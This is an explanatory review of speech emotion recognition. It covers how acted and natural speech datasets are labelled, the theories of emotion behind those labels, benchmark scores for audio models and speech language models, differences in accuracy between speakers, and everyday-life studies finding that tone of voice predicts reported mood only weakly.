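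The first score measures how well the software can recover an instruction given to a performer, and the second measures how well it can predict a vote. The difference between them therefore does not show that the software is worse at recognising emotion in the second case. The vote is partly unpredictable. Classifiers trained on the votes were right 92% of the time when all five listeners agreed, but only 48% when the vote was tied. The researchers broke ties by the order of the emotions in their list, so a classifier could be marked wrong for choosing an emotion that had as many votes as the official winner.

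The two kinds of label also overlap a lot in this collection. Classifiers trained on the performed emotion predicted the listeners' most common answer about as well as classifiers trained on those answers (0.739 and 0.731, averaged over nine set-ups). That makes sense for performers who are trying to be understood, but people on the phone to a bank have no instruction to follow and may be trying to hide their mood.

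### Acted speech in research with practical aims

Much of the field still relies on actors, including for work with medical aims. For *Unrequited Emotions* (April 2026), Wong, Talat and colleagues drew a random sample from 959 papers in leading speech and machine-learning venues and examined the 88 on speech emotion recognition. They noted why each paper described its work as useful and which recordings it used.

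About 64% of the papers used at least one of six speech collections, and 35% used no others. IEMOCAP appeared in 41% of the papers, the German collection EMO-DB in 17%, RAVDESS in 9%, and SUSAS, MSP-Improv and RECOLA in 7% each. IEMOCAP, EMO-DB, RAVDESS and MSP-Improv consist of acted speech. RECOLA is spontaneous, and SUSAS includes both simulated and real stress.

Sixteen papers gave healthcare, nearly always mental health, as a reason for the research. Three of these used only recordings that the researchers had collected for the purpose, and two used SUSAS. The other 11 tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech. An actor performing sadness may sound unlike a patient with depression, who may not sound sad at all. Anger, neutral speech, sadness and happiness each appeared in about two-thirds or more of the papers, at least twice as often as any other emotion, but Wong and colleagues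 saw no sign that these four suited the proposed uses better than others.

They accept that researchers need not reproduce the conditions of real use, and that shared collections make it possible to compare methods. The sample is also small, at 88 papers, and 50 of them come from one conference series. Still, the papers show that researchers can improve their scores for years on recordings that have little to do with the problem they name in their introductions.

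### What "angry" means in three theories

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and three theories give different meanings to the label "angry". This problem is harder than a shortage of natural speech recordings, and even unlimited recordings would not solve it.

Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions treats anger as one of a few evolved, universal emotions, each with its own bodily changes and facial expression. On this view, a speaker either is or is not angry, so a label can be wrong, and agreement among listeners is good evidence because people evolved to recognise the signs. According to *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025), Ekman accepted that basic emotions have variants and can blend, but thought the boundaries between them should stay distinct. The emotion categories in most datasets draw heavily on this theory. However, brain-imaging studies have not found a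 distinct pattern for each basic emotion, and as Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues argued in their review of vocal emotion, nobody has found a distinct sound for each one either.

In appraisal theories, which Scherer helped to develop, an emotion arises from a person's evaluation of an event, including whether it is new, pleasant, relevant to their goals and personally important. "Angry" is shorthand for a typical pattern of evaluations, for example that something unpleasant is blocking a goal. The evaluations can differ even when the word is the same, which helps to explain why rage and cold anger sound different. The voice might reveal only part of the pattern, such as how urgent the matter seems. A better dataset might record what the speaker thought was happening.

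*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain combines a basic feeling, more or less pleasant and aroused, with concepts learned from experience. The same bodily sensations can become "anxiety" in one situation and "excitement" in another. If this is right, whether a feeling is anger depends on the speaker's concepts, culture and circumstances, and there may be no anger in the sound for a model to detect. Labeling clips without context would then risk measuring the wrong thing. The listeners who label MSP-Podcast clips hear between 2.75 and 11 seconds of a conversation, which is often too little to learn what it is about.

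The cross-cultural evidence does not settle the matter. Listeners recognize emotions across cultures, which fits Ekman's theory, but they do better with speakers from their own culture, which fits a role for learned concepts. A label that records what listeners heard means much the same thing in all three theories, but a claim about what the speaker feels depends on the theory.

### The validity objection and the replies to it

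Critics object when developers train a system on listeners' impressions and then sell it as a way to know how customers or job candidates feel, because accuracy against those labels is not evidence that the system can detect feelings. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work, many of which treated the output as the truth about a person's inner state, to be used in decisions about hiring, firing or calling the police.

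Jacobs and Wallach describe the general problem. Nobody can observe a construct like anger directly, so researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. Some constructs are also contested, meaning that informed people understand them in conflicting ways. A developer then has to choose a definition before anyone can test the measure, even if raters agree closely. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), an audit of published measures, gives an example from text, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The collection's creators had reported how well their raters agreed, but had not tested whether the labels were distinct from the comments' topic, style or length, or checked them against any real-world outcome.

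Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classify emotion-analysis systems by their theory of emotion and by the data they use as a proxy for it. They ask for "clear alignment between conceptual models, data, norms, and aims", which they regard as necessary but not sufficient. Most of the healthcare papers in Wong's survey would fail this requirement, because they aim to detect a patient's real state but use performances as data.

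One developer's reply is that predicting perceived emotion is a legitimate task if the developer calls it that. I think this is right as far as it goes. A company that wants to know whether its operators sound friendly to customers cares about perception, not the operators' feelings.

The labels should then come from people like those customers, and the output should read "most listeners would hear irritation" instead of "irritated". Giordano and colleagues make a similar distinction for sound archives, where one user may want clips an actor performed as sad and another may want clips that sound sad to an audience.

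Perceived emotion is a poor substitute for felt emotion when the speaker's feelings do matter, as in mental health. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, a 2025 study of simulated customer-service dialogues, Krippendorff's alpha between participants' own labels and those of outside observers averaged only about 0.21. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that even a measure that is valid on average for a group does not entitle a company to overrule one person's account of their own emotion. The paper holds that the speaker keeps the authority to interpret the emotion, even if constructed-emotion theory makes self-knowledge doubtful too. This is a claim about who should decide, and it does not imply that every self-report is accurate.

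Another reply is that developers need not give each clip a single emotion label. Chou proposes keeping every clip and labelling it with each emotion that gets more than an even share of the votes. With four possible emotions the threshold is 25%, so a clip with two votes for anger, two for sadness and one for neutral counts as both angry and sad. Developers can also train a model to predict each emotion's share of the votes. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the target is 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise.

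The Brier score measures how close a prediction comes to such a target by adding the squared errors for each emotion. A model that is certain of joy scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and one that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 scores a perfect 0. Both would count as correct under the plurality rule. When Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on the full votes, the average Brier score improved from 0.236 to 0.162, while unweighted average recall barely changed (0.731 to 0.736). The classifiers became better at showing when listeners would disagree. Five votes are still a small sample, and Feng and colleagues randomly dropped some of the votes for common emotions during training so that their model would not depend too closely on one panel.

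Rating scales avoid categories. Raters of MSP-Podcast also scored each clip from 1 to 7 for valence, arousal and dominance, and the label is the average. But they agreed only moderately on these scales too, with alphas of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.39. Averaging can hide disagreement. If two raters give a clip 1 and 7 for valence, the average is 4, the same as if both had rated it neutral.

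## How well emotion recognisers reproduce listeners' judgements

Even a company that claims only to predict listeners' judgements needs to know how often its software is right. On podcast recordings with four possible emotions, the best model in a large 2025 comparison had an unweighted average recall of 65%, where guessing would give 25%. With eight emotions, the winner of that year's Interspeech competition scored 43%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Models can score 80% on recordings of actors. On natural speech, much of their accuracy comes from the words spoken.

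### Fifteen years of models on the same recordings

Published scores are a poor guide to progress because researchers keep changing which recordings they use and rarely rerun older methods. To compare methods fairly, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 audio models under the same conditions for *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*. The oldest designs were small networks that used hand-made acoustic features. The newest were transformers, the type of network used in large language models, and had already been trained on large amounts of speech.

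They used two collections of unacted speech. The first was the German recordings from the 2009 challenge, in which children talked to a robot dog. Models had to separate negative from non-negative speech or, in a harder version, choose among five classes. The second was a release of MSP-Podcast, from which they kept only clips labelled anger, happiness, sadness or neutral. The table shows unweighted average recall.

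| Recordings | Guessing | 2009 entries combined | Best audio model | Best model using only a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, two classes | 0.500 | 0.712 | 0.717 | 0.667 |
| Children, five classes | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.454 | 0.401 |
| Podcasts, four emotions | 0.250 | none | 0.650 | 0.564 |

On the two-class task, the best new model beat the combined 2009 entries by half a percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.706 to 0.728, includes the combined entries' score. The comparison also favours the new models, because the researchers deliberately chose the settings that did best on the test data, to see how well the models could score. With standard settings, the best model reached 0.692, below the 0.703 of the best single entry in 2009.

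There was more progress on the podcasts. The better of two small networks using eGeMAPS features scored 0.491, while a version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.650. That version had already been trained to rate arousal, valence and dominance on recordings from the same collection, but a large network without this advantage still scored 0.624.

Across all 43 models, there was almost no correlation between a model's year and its score (0.05 to 0.12, depending on the task), but the uncertainty was large enough to allow a moderate trend in either direction. The researchers had the resources to train only the three smallest versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition network, and they left out models that connect audio to a large language model. Several networks did no better than guessing with the standard settings, and changing the settings changed scores a great deal. The study therefore suggests that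 some reported advances came from more careful tuning, but it doesn't show that the field has reached a limit.

The researchers also mixed the podcast clips with recordings of city noise, at the same strength as the speech. The score of the best model with standard settings fell from 0.609 to 0.546. On the children's recordings, the clips that many models got wrong were only weakly related to the clips on which human raters disagreed (correlations of 0.33 and 0.20 for the two tasks), so a model can fail on a clip that every listener finds obvious.

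### Eight emotions in the 2025 competition

The Interspeech 2025 competition used 3,200 podcast clips, 400 for each of eight emotions. The organisers ranked entries by macro-F1. The F1 score for an emotion combines recall, the share of its clips that the program finds, with precision, the share of the program's guesses of that emotion that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

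Macro-F1 is the average over the eight emotions. Random guessing would score about 12.5%.

The organisers' baseline scored 32.93%. The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models, 12 of which also used an automatic transcript. It scored 43.16%, with an accuracy of 43.19%, or about 1,382 of the 3,200 clips. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) came fourth among 166 submissions with 41.81%. Its team finished training one of their models after the deadline, and the organisers scored the new version at 44.02%. Feng and colleagues report that the best team in a similar 2024 competition reached about 35%, so programs are improving. They still mislabel more than half of the clips, although listeners had agreed on these clips.

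In a second task, entrants predicted average ratings for arousal, valence and dominance. The winning system's agreement with the raters averaged 0.608 out of 1, compared with 0.580 for the baseline. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which did best on arousal (0.683) and worst on dominance (0.498).

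The averages hide large differences between emotions. Dutta and colleagues broke down their results by emotion on a practice set with 326 clips of each. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for their best sound-only model, a model they trained on transcripts alone, and all five of their models combined.

| Emotion | Sound only | Transcript only | Five models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 63 | 43 | 63 |
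| Sadness | 51 | 47 | 56 |
| Anger | 51 | 37 | 51 |
| Neutral | 37 | 20 | 40 |
| Surprise | 37 | 33 | 43 |
| Disgust | 32 | 37 | 36 |
| Fear | 17 | 28 | 26 |
| Contempt | 14 | 23 | 23 |

From sound alone, the model recognised contempt and fear barely better than chance. One reason is that these emotions are rare in the training data, which has about 26 neutral clips for every frightened one. Adding the speaker's words helped most with the three rarest emotions. A safety product designed to detect fear in the voice would rely on one of the weakest abilities of current software.

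Finer distinctions are hard for people too. *VOICENET* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, September 2026) includes a test with 40 emotions on natural speech, in which three psychology experts listened to clips and said whether a particular emotion was present. The experts agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.086). The best model reached a balanced accuracy (another name for unweighted average recall) of 0.702 against the experts' majority answer, whereas one expert predicted another's answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.562.

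This doesn't mean that the model recognises emotions better than the experts. The majority view of three people who barely agree is an unreliable standard, and the researchers used the test answers to set a separate threshold for each emotion, which raises every model's score. Models made for general sounds, whose outputs had almost no relationship with the experts' ratings, still scored 0.54 to 0.59 by this method, so 0.702 is less far above chance than it seems.

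### Acted speech and results that others cannot reproduce

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested their podcast-trained models on two acted collections, without further training. The model that had scored 0.609 on podcasts scored 0.806 on EMO-DB, where guessing would again give 0.25, even though EMO-DB is in German and the podcasts are in English. The researchers attribute the higher score to acted emotions being very typical examples, which are easier to recognise. EMO-DB's makers originally intended it for building synthetic voices, which need clear examples.

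Acted speech is not always this easy to classify. On IEMOCAP, which includes improvised conversations between actors, the model scored 0.617, about the same as on podcasts.

IEMOCAP's problem is that it has no official division into training and test recordings. Its ten speakers talk in pairs, and some researchers hold back one speaker at a time for testing while others hold back a pair. *Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-scale Feature Representation* (2022) used random splits, which can put the same speaker in both training and test recordings. Its researchers acknowledge that choosing a favourable split can produce high accuracy. They also say they first left out a validation set (separate recordings for choosing settings) because recent studies had done so and they wanted comparable results. When they added one and repeated the random split, the unweighted average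 recall of one older model varied by about five percentage points around its average, which is more than the improvement many papers claim.

Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, reviewed studies that used IEMOCAP and found that their varied assumptions and uses of the dataset make results hard to reproduce or generalise. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark intended to fix such problems, reports that about 81% of papers have results that others cannot reproduce. These results cannot be checked, but they are not necessarily wrong, since a paper may be impossible to reproduce simply because it leaves out the data split or the code. EMO-SUPERB sets five fixed splits for IEMOCAP, each with three pairs of speakers for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing.

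### How much comes from the words

Like the earlier experiment with synthetic speech, later studies suggest that embeddings improve predictions of pleasantness largely because they encode words.

Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers*, compared a model that used pitch and basic frequency measurements with one that used embeddings from Whisper. The embeddings raised agreement with raters on valence from 0.39 to 0.64, but on arousal only from 0.62 to 0.65. The gain on valence may come from information about the words, since Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, though the embeddings could also capture subtle changes in voice quality that the simpler measurements miss. In Lertpetchpun's experiments, adding an explicit representation of the transcript also helped valence most, raising agreement by 0.033,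 compared with 0.016 for arousal and 0.008 for dominance.

Noise also affects the two ratings differently. When Mitra and colleagues increased the background noise from light to heavy (from 15 to 5 decibels below the speech), their Whisper-based model lost 0.07 on arousal but only 0.02 on valence. One would expect this if valence depends on the words, which Whisper can often make out through noise.

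Models can do surprisingly well without any audio. In the replication study, a language model given automatic transcripts of the podcasts scored 0.564, which would have placed it third among the 43 audio models with standard settings. Even on the children's recordings, which are mostly simple commands to the robot, transcripts alone were enough to score 0.667, where guessing would give 0.5. The children evidently used different words when they were annoyed.

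The replication study also found that the transformers were poor at representing some aspects of tone. Simple formulas could accurately estimate a speaker's average pitch from the best model's internal numbers (a correlation of 0.96), but not how much the pitch varied (0.24). Variation in pitch might help distinguish elation from hot anger.

Recognisers can legitimately use words to predict listeners' judgements, because the people who labelled the podcasts heard the words too. Using them becomes a problem when they conflict with the speaker's tone, as in sarcasm or when a customer says "fine" in an angry voice.

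### Do speech language models hear tone?

Developers increasingly use speech language models, which accept recordings directly and can answer questions about them or hold a conversation. Most of them started as text models. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the LISTEN benchmark to test whether such models use the sound of a recording as well as its words. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four groups. In the first, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. In the second, words and tone convey the same emotion. The third contains sarcastic speech, in which they conflict, and the fourth contains wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs.

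The table gives accuracy in per cent when the five audio models heard only the recording.

| Recordings | Random guessing | Always the most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 12.5 | 16.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Words and tone match | 6.7 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 42.4 |
| Words and tone conflict | 10.0 | 39.0 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| No words | 12.5 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 22.7 |

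Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe speech rather than listen to it. The last two rows support this conclusion, since no model did better there than always giving the most common answer. But that is a demanding standard, because the models could not know which answer was most common. With neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about twice as often as that strategy, so it must have used the tone to some extent. When it also had the transcript, which contained no clue to the emotion, its accuracy rose to 41.7%. Adding the transcript cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%.

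*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) later tested six models on conflicts between words and tone. When the conflict was about emotion, the models followed the words in 69% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. In trials about sarcasm or pacing, they did so in only 21% to 65%. The researchers excluded 95 of the 399 emotion trials because at least one model had not given a valid answer, and most of these failures came from a single model.

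Models could ignore tone because the information never reaches the part that produces the answer, or because that part does not use it. *Represented but Ignored*, an August 2026 study, tested four models by training simple classifiers on their internal signals. In three of them, the signal passed to the language model still contained information about emotion and intonation, but Phi-4 had lost much of the emotional information by that point. The study therefore suggests that better training might fix the problem in most of these models without new audio components. Instructions alone seem not to be enough, as *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models mostly followed the text even when told to trust the voice.

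According to the same paper, such tests are often flawed because they compare a model that hears the recording with a different model that reads the transcript. The results then reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of the sound, which can even reverse the apparent effect of a conflict between words and tone.

Commercial voice assistants give mixed results. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o was right in 50.3% of 1,000 paired comparisons, about the 50% expected from guessing. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored from 55% to 97%, depending on the test. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested more recent assistants, including on whether they respond suitably when a user's tone changes the meaning of an ambiguous message. On this measure, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 3.34 and Inworld Cascade-3 scored 3.36. Inworld's system is of a type that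 usually converts speech to text before a language model replies. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that such systems cannot react to the voice, because the transcript leaves out tone. Unless Inworld's system adds notes about tone to the transcript, its result shows that an assistant can score well on this measure without detecting tone.

The benchmark also compared assistants' scores with audio and with text alone. Audio raised GPT-Realtime-2's score by a consistent 0.17 but barely raised the scores of three Gemini systems. At least one current assistant therefore seems to benefit from hearing the voice, but only slightly.

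### Differences between speakers

A recogniser with a good average can still work badly for many individuals. Mitra and colleagues at Apple calculated unweighted average recall separately for each speaker in a podcast test with six emotions, where guessing would give 0.17. Their Whisper-based model scored 0.68 overall, but it scored above 0.75 for only about 5% of speakers and above 0.5 for 39%. Part of this spread is due to chance, since a person with only one angry clip can score only 0 or 1 for anger. But a model with a much better average than the simple pitch-based model (0.69 against 0.58) scored above 0.75 for hardly any more speakers, so improvements in the average may not reach everyone.

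Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured inequality between speakers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a model works equally well for everyone and 1 if one person gets all the benefit. On the podcasts it averaged 0.329 across the models that beat guessing, so the scores of two randomly chosen speakers differed on average by about 66% of the mean score. On the children's two-class task it was only 0.078. More accurate models tended to perform more equally across speakers on the podcasts, but newer and larger models performed less equally on the children's recordings.

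Mitra and colleagues found that recall was above 0.75 for about 14% of the men and 7% of the women in Apple's own recordings of 85 people. If the group was evenly split, that is roughly six men and three women, which is weak evidence about the size of any gap between the sexes. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that training a model to predict the speaker's gender alongside emotion slightly improved its average agreement with raters, from 0.659 to 0.661.

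Older people are largely missing from the data. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, cite a review in which only five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. In their own experiment, 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danish adults aged 55 to 82 said "It is time to get ready" in Danish and English, trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. A model trained on English podcasts placed each recording on scales of valence and arousal, and the researchers measured its distance from the intended emotion. They found no significant difference between the age groups or the languages. With only 24 speakers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and acted versions of one sentence may not show differences that would appear in conversation.

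How much a model's training language matters depends on the cues it uses. The English-trained model scored 0.806 on German actors, which shows that strong vocal cues can carry over between related languages. But on the German children's recordings, the best model for the five-class task was a small version of Whisper, which had learned to transcribe German, and the researchers attribute its success partly to that training.

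Accents could also cause errors within one language. Borre and colleagues note that models trained on the standard form of a language often do worse with other varieties. Accents can differ in rhythm and pitch, and a model may misclassify these differences as emotion. A speech recogniser that mistranscribes an accent also passes the wrong words to the emotion model. A call centre with customers from many regions would need to test the model separately on each group.

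## Whether a voice shows what the speaker feels

The scores in the previous section measure how well software reproduces listeners' judgements. To find out whether a voice shows what the speaker feels, researchers have to ask the speaker, preferably within minutes of the recording. Several teams have used phones to prompt people to rate their mood and then speak. For speakers the software had not been trained on, the sound of the voice predicted mood only slightly better than chance. The words predicted it better, at least when people had been asked to talk about their feelings.

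### Short recordings from 934 students

*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, August 2026) analyzed recordings that psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin made in 2018. Three times a day for three weeks, an app asked the students to rate how content and how sad they felt, on four-point scales, and how much energy they had, on a five-point scale. The researchers used energy as the measure of arousal. The app then asked the students to record a clip in which they "describe the situation you are in, and your current thoughts and feelings". The researchers removed very short clips and clips with more than one speaker, which left 12,285 recordings from 934 students, averaging 25 seconds of speech.

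They described each recording in four ways. The first was the 88 eGeMAPS features, such as pitch, loudness and pauses. The second was a speech embedding from a version of wav2vec 2.0 that its developers had trained to rate emotion. The other two came from a software transcript of the speech. One was a count of words in 99 categories, such as positive emotion or health. The other was a text embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a language model produced to represent the meaning of the whole transcript.

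The researchers trained models to predict the students' ratings and tested them only on students who were not in the training data. The table shows the median correlation between predicted and reported mood over 50 rounds of testing.

| Input to the model | Contentment | Energy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features (eGeMAPS) | 0.15 | 0.11 | No usable prediction |
| Speech embedding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
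| Word categories | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Text embedding | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For sadness, the model with acoustic features predicted practically the same value for every recording, so there was no correlation to calculate. The students rarely reported being sad (averaging 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 3), which gave the models little to learn from.

The speech embedding did almost as well as the transcript. Koch and colleagues think this is likely because a speech embedding also encodes words, so the result is not clear evidence that tone reveals mood. Once a model had the text embedding, adding the other three inputs raised the correlation by only 0.01 for contentment and sadness and 0.03 for energy.

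The prompt asked students to describe their feelings, which gave their words an advantage over their voices. A student who says "I'm exhausted" has largely answered the question about energy. To test how much this mattered, the researchers hid 68 explicit emotion words, such as "happy" and "angry", from the models. The correlations for text embeddings fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the rest of what the students said was also informative. For example, students who used words about illness tended to report less energy. Even so, people's words will reveal more when they are asked to describe their feelings than when they are ordering a taxi.

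The recordings may also have missed some signs of mood in the voice, because the students used different phones and held them at different distances. Better microphones might give a higher figure than 0.15, but most commercial uses also depend on whatever phone the speaker has. The students had no obvious reason to hide their mood, unlike a job applicant or an employee whose boss is monitoring the call.

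### From correlations to odds

One way to interpret a correlation of 0.15 is to ask how often the software would correctly judge whether the speaker was more content or less content than in the median recording. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The answer is simple to calculate if predicted and reported mood both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are jointly normal. Draw a graph with reported mood on one axis and, on the other, the part of the prediction that has nothing to do with mood. On a standard scale, the recordings form a circular cloud. The prediction is then a third line through the centre, at an angle to the mood axis, and the cosine of that angle is the correlation. If the correlation is 1, the angle is zero and the prediction is always on the right side. If it is 0, the angle is 90 degrees and the prediction is right half the time. In between, the prediction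 is wrong for recordings in two wedges of the circle, each as wide as the angle. This gives

share on the right side = 1 − angle ÷ 180 degrees.

Koch and colleagues report rank correlations, which are slightly smaller than ordinary correlations under these assumptions. Their 0.15 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.157 and an angle of 81 degrees, so the prediction is right about 55% of the time. Their 0.37 from all four inputs corresponds to 0.385 and an angle of 67 degrees, so the prediction is right about 63% of the time. These percentages are also the chances that the software correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen recordings came from the more contented speaker.

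These percentages are approximate, because many students gave the same answer on a four-point scale. The method makes little sense for sadness, where so many answers were at or near zero. The correlation of 0.15 is also uncertain, since it varied from 0.04 to 0.20 over the middle 95% of test rounds, which corresponds to 51% to 57%.

The mood ratings could be part of the problem, since a single question is an imperfect measure of a feeling. If the contentment ratings had a reliability of 0.6 (an assumed figure), Spearman's formula from an earlier section would put the correlation with the students' true contentment at about 0.2, and the software would be right about 56% of the time instead of 55%. Noisy ratings therefore cannot explain most of the weakness.

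### When everyone reads the same sentences

The words people choose affect the acoustic features of their speech. Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, removed this influence by having participants read given sentences aloud. Some sentences were positive ("My team won yesterday"), some negative ("Nobody is interested in my life") and some neutral ("The plate is on the round table"). The 560 participants were Germans aged 18 to 65, from a sample recruited to resemble the German population. They recorded the sentences on a phone in the evening and rated how pleasant and how activated they felt. The phone calculated the acoustic features and deleted the audio.

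For new speakers, predictions from the eGeMAPS features had a correlation of 0.12 with reported arousal and 0.02 with reported pleasantness, equivalent to about 54% and 51% of predictions falling on the correct side of the median. A much larger set of 6,373 features barely helped (0.13 and 0.03). A model identified the speaker's sex from the same recordings with a balanced accuracy of about 92%, so the phones did not record mostly noise. However, men's and women's voices differ so much in pitch that even a mediocre recording would show it.

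People probably put less feeling into reading a sentence about a plate than into talking about their day, so this study may underestimate how much tone reveals in conversation. But it is the cleanest test of tone alone in everyday life, and its result for pleasantness was close to zero.

### Changes within the same person

Both studies tested the models on new speakers, so a correct prediction could reflect either a person's general contentment or a passing good mood. The voice might be a better guide to changes in one person's mood, because recordings of the same speaker can be compared with each other.

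*Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (Li, Maddala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a voice shows what the speaker feels. In the study, 289 students at one American university used a voice-diary app for about seven weeks on average. They received prompts such as "Describe a place you like to visit" about three times a week, and also chose emojis to show their mood. On days when a student's voice was lower and quieter than usual for that student, they tended to report a worse mood. Students whose voices were lower or quieter than other students' did not report worse moods.

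The effects were small. When a student's pitch was one standard deviation higher than usual, the odds of a negative mood were 0.78 times as high. For a student in a negative mood on half of all days, this would reduce the chance from 50% to 44%. The effect on a typical day would be smaller, because Li and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over everyone's recordings, men's and women's together, and one person's pitch does not usually vary that much. A change a third as large would reduce the chance only to about 48%.

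No voice feature had a reliable link with arousal, or with how lonely or accepted the students felt. Only 6% of the weekly answers indicated low acceptance, so there were few changes in it to detect. Stress was linked only to how often the students started a new burst of speech and to how positive their words were, not to pitch, loudness or voice quality. The researchers still call voice measures "highly sensitive" to stress and to daily mood, which is too strong. They did not test whether the measures could predict a student's mood in new recordings, and they matched recordings with moods from the same day, which could be hours apart.

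For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022), Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues asked Dutch-speaking participants, ten times a day for two weeks, to rate their emotions and then record about a minute of speech on "what you have done and how it made you feel". Participants often skipped the recording, and 51 of them supplied 1,015 recordings in total. When people felt happier than usual, they spoke more loudly and paused less. The reliable correlations with emotions ranged in size from 0.11 to 0.23 for acoustic features and from 0.11 to 0.25 for words. No acoustic feature had a reliable link with anger or anxiety.

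The researchers then predicted ratings they had held back. Acoustic features explained at most 5% of the variation, and the words at most 10%. Explaining 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so the software would be right about 57% of the time on whether someone felt better or worse than normal for them. This is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers had used all the recordings, including the held-back ones, to decide which features to consider.

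Weidman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *(Not) Hearing Happiness*, had less success predicting changes in people's happiness from acoustic features of everyday recordings, which included background sounds as well as speech. In three studies with a total sample of 20,197, they used three types of machine learning and two sets of features, but the predictions were barely better than chance. Human coders' judgments of the recordings did not help either.

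*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analysed the recordings from one of these studies again and reported a different result for human listeners. The 185 students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and they rated their emotions four times a day. Up to six research assistants listened to about three minutes of sound from each hour that a student had rated. The assistants' average ratings tracked changes in a student's positive emotion fairly well (a standardised coefficient of 0.37, comparable to a correlation) and changes in negative emotion weakly (0.16). The researchers included only periods in which the student talked a fair amount, which may partly explain why the assistants did better than the coders in the other analysis. The assistants could also hear words, laughter and other people, so their success is not evidence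 about tone alone.

The table compares what the studies found about the sound of the voice.

| Study | Comparison | Pleasant mood | Arousal or energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, Texas | New speakers | Correlation 0.15 | Correlation 0.11 |
| Koch and colleagues, Germany | New speakers | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.12 |
| Carlier and colleagues | Same person over time | Louder, fewer pauses | Louder, fewer pauses |
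| Li and colleagues | Same person over time | Higher, louder | No reliable link |
| Weidman and colleagues | Same person over time | Barely above chance | Not tested |

The findings conflict most clearly on arousal, which actors convey strongly by voice. Li and colleagues suggest that arousal is hard to report with emojis and may be less audible in ordinary speech than in acting. Both explanations are plausible, and the correlations of 0.11 and 0.12 in the other studies support the second. The findings also conflict on pitch, which had the strongest link with mood in the American diaries but no reliable link with happiness in the Dutch-speaking sample. The results for happiness are easier to reconcile. With thousands of recordings, researchers can be confident that people speak a little more loudly when happy, even if the difference is too small to tell anyone's mood from a single recording.

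Words are not always a good guide either. In the everyday conversations that Sun and colleagues transcribed, the number of positive or negative emotion words did not reliably track how the students said they felt, although the same type of word count worked reasonably well in Texas. The simplest explanation for the difference is the prompt. Students rarely state their mood in everyday conversation, and a word such as "great" can be sarcastic. How much the students talked was a better clue, with a coefficient of 0.20 for positive emotion.

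### Models fitted to one person

The main reply to these weak results is that a single model doesn't suit everyone. If one person goes quiet when angry and another gets louder, a general model will average the two and find no link between loudness and anger. Koch and colleagues themselves recommend personalised models as a next step, and so does *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues, 2024), which studied patients' speech.

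There is little direct evidence on emotion in the voice. Carlier and colleagues let the effect of each acoustic feature differ from person to person, and the features still explained no more than 5% of the variation. But the study had only about 20 recordings per person on average, which is few for learning individual habits. The most encouraging result concerns tiredness. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (2024), models fitted to individuals distinguished recordings made before and after two nights of reduced sleep with an average balanced accuracy of 85%, better than models for the whole group. But losing sleep is a larger and more uniform change than an ordinary shift in mood. A model that compares one person's recordings from before and after can also pick up other differences between the sessions, such as microphone position.

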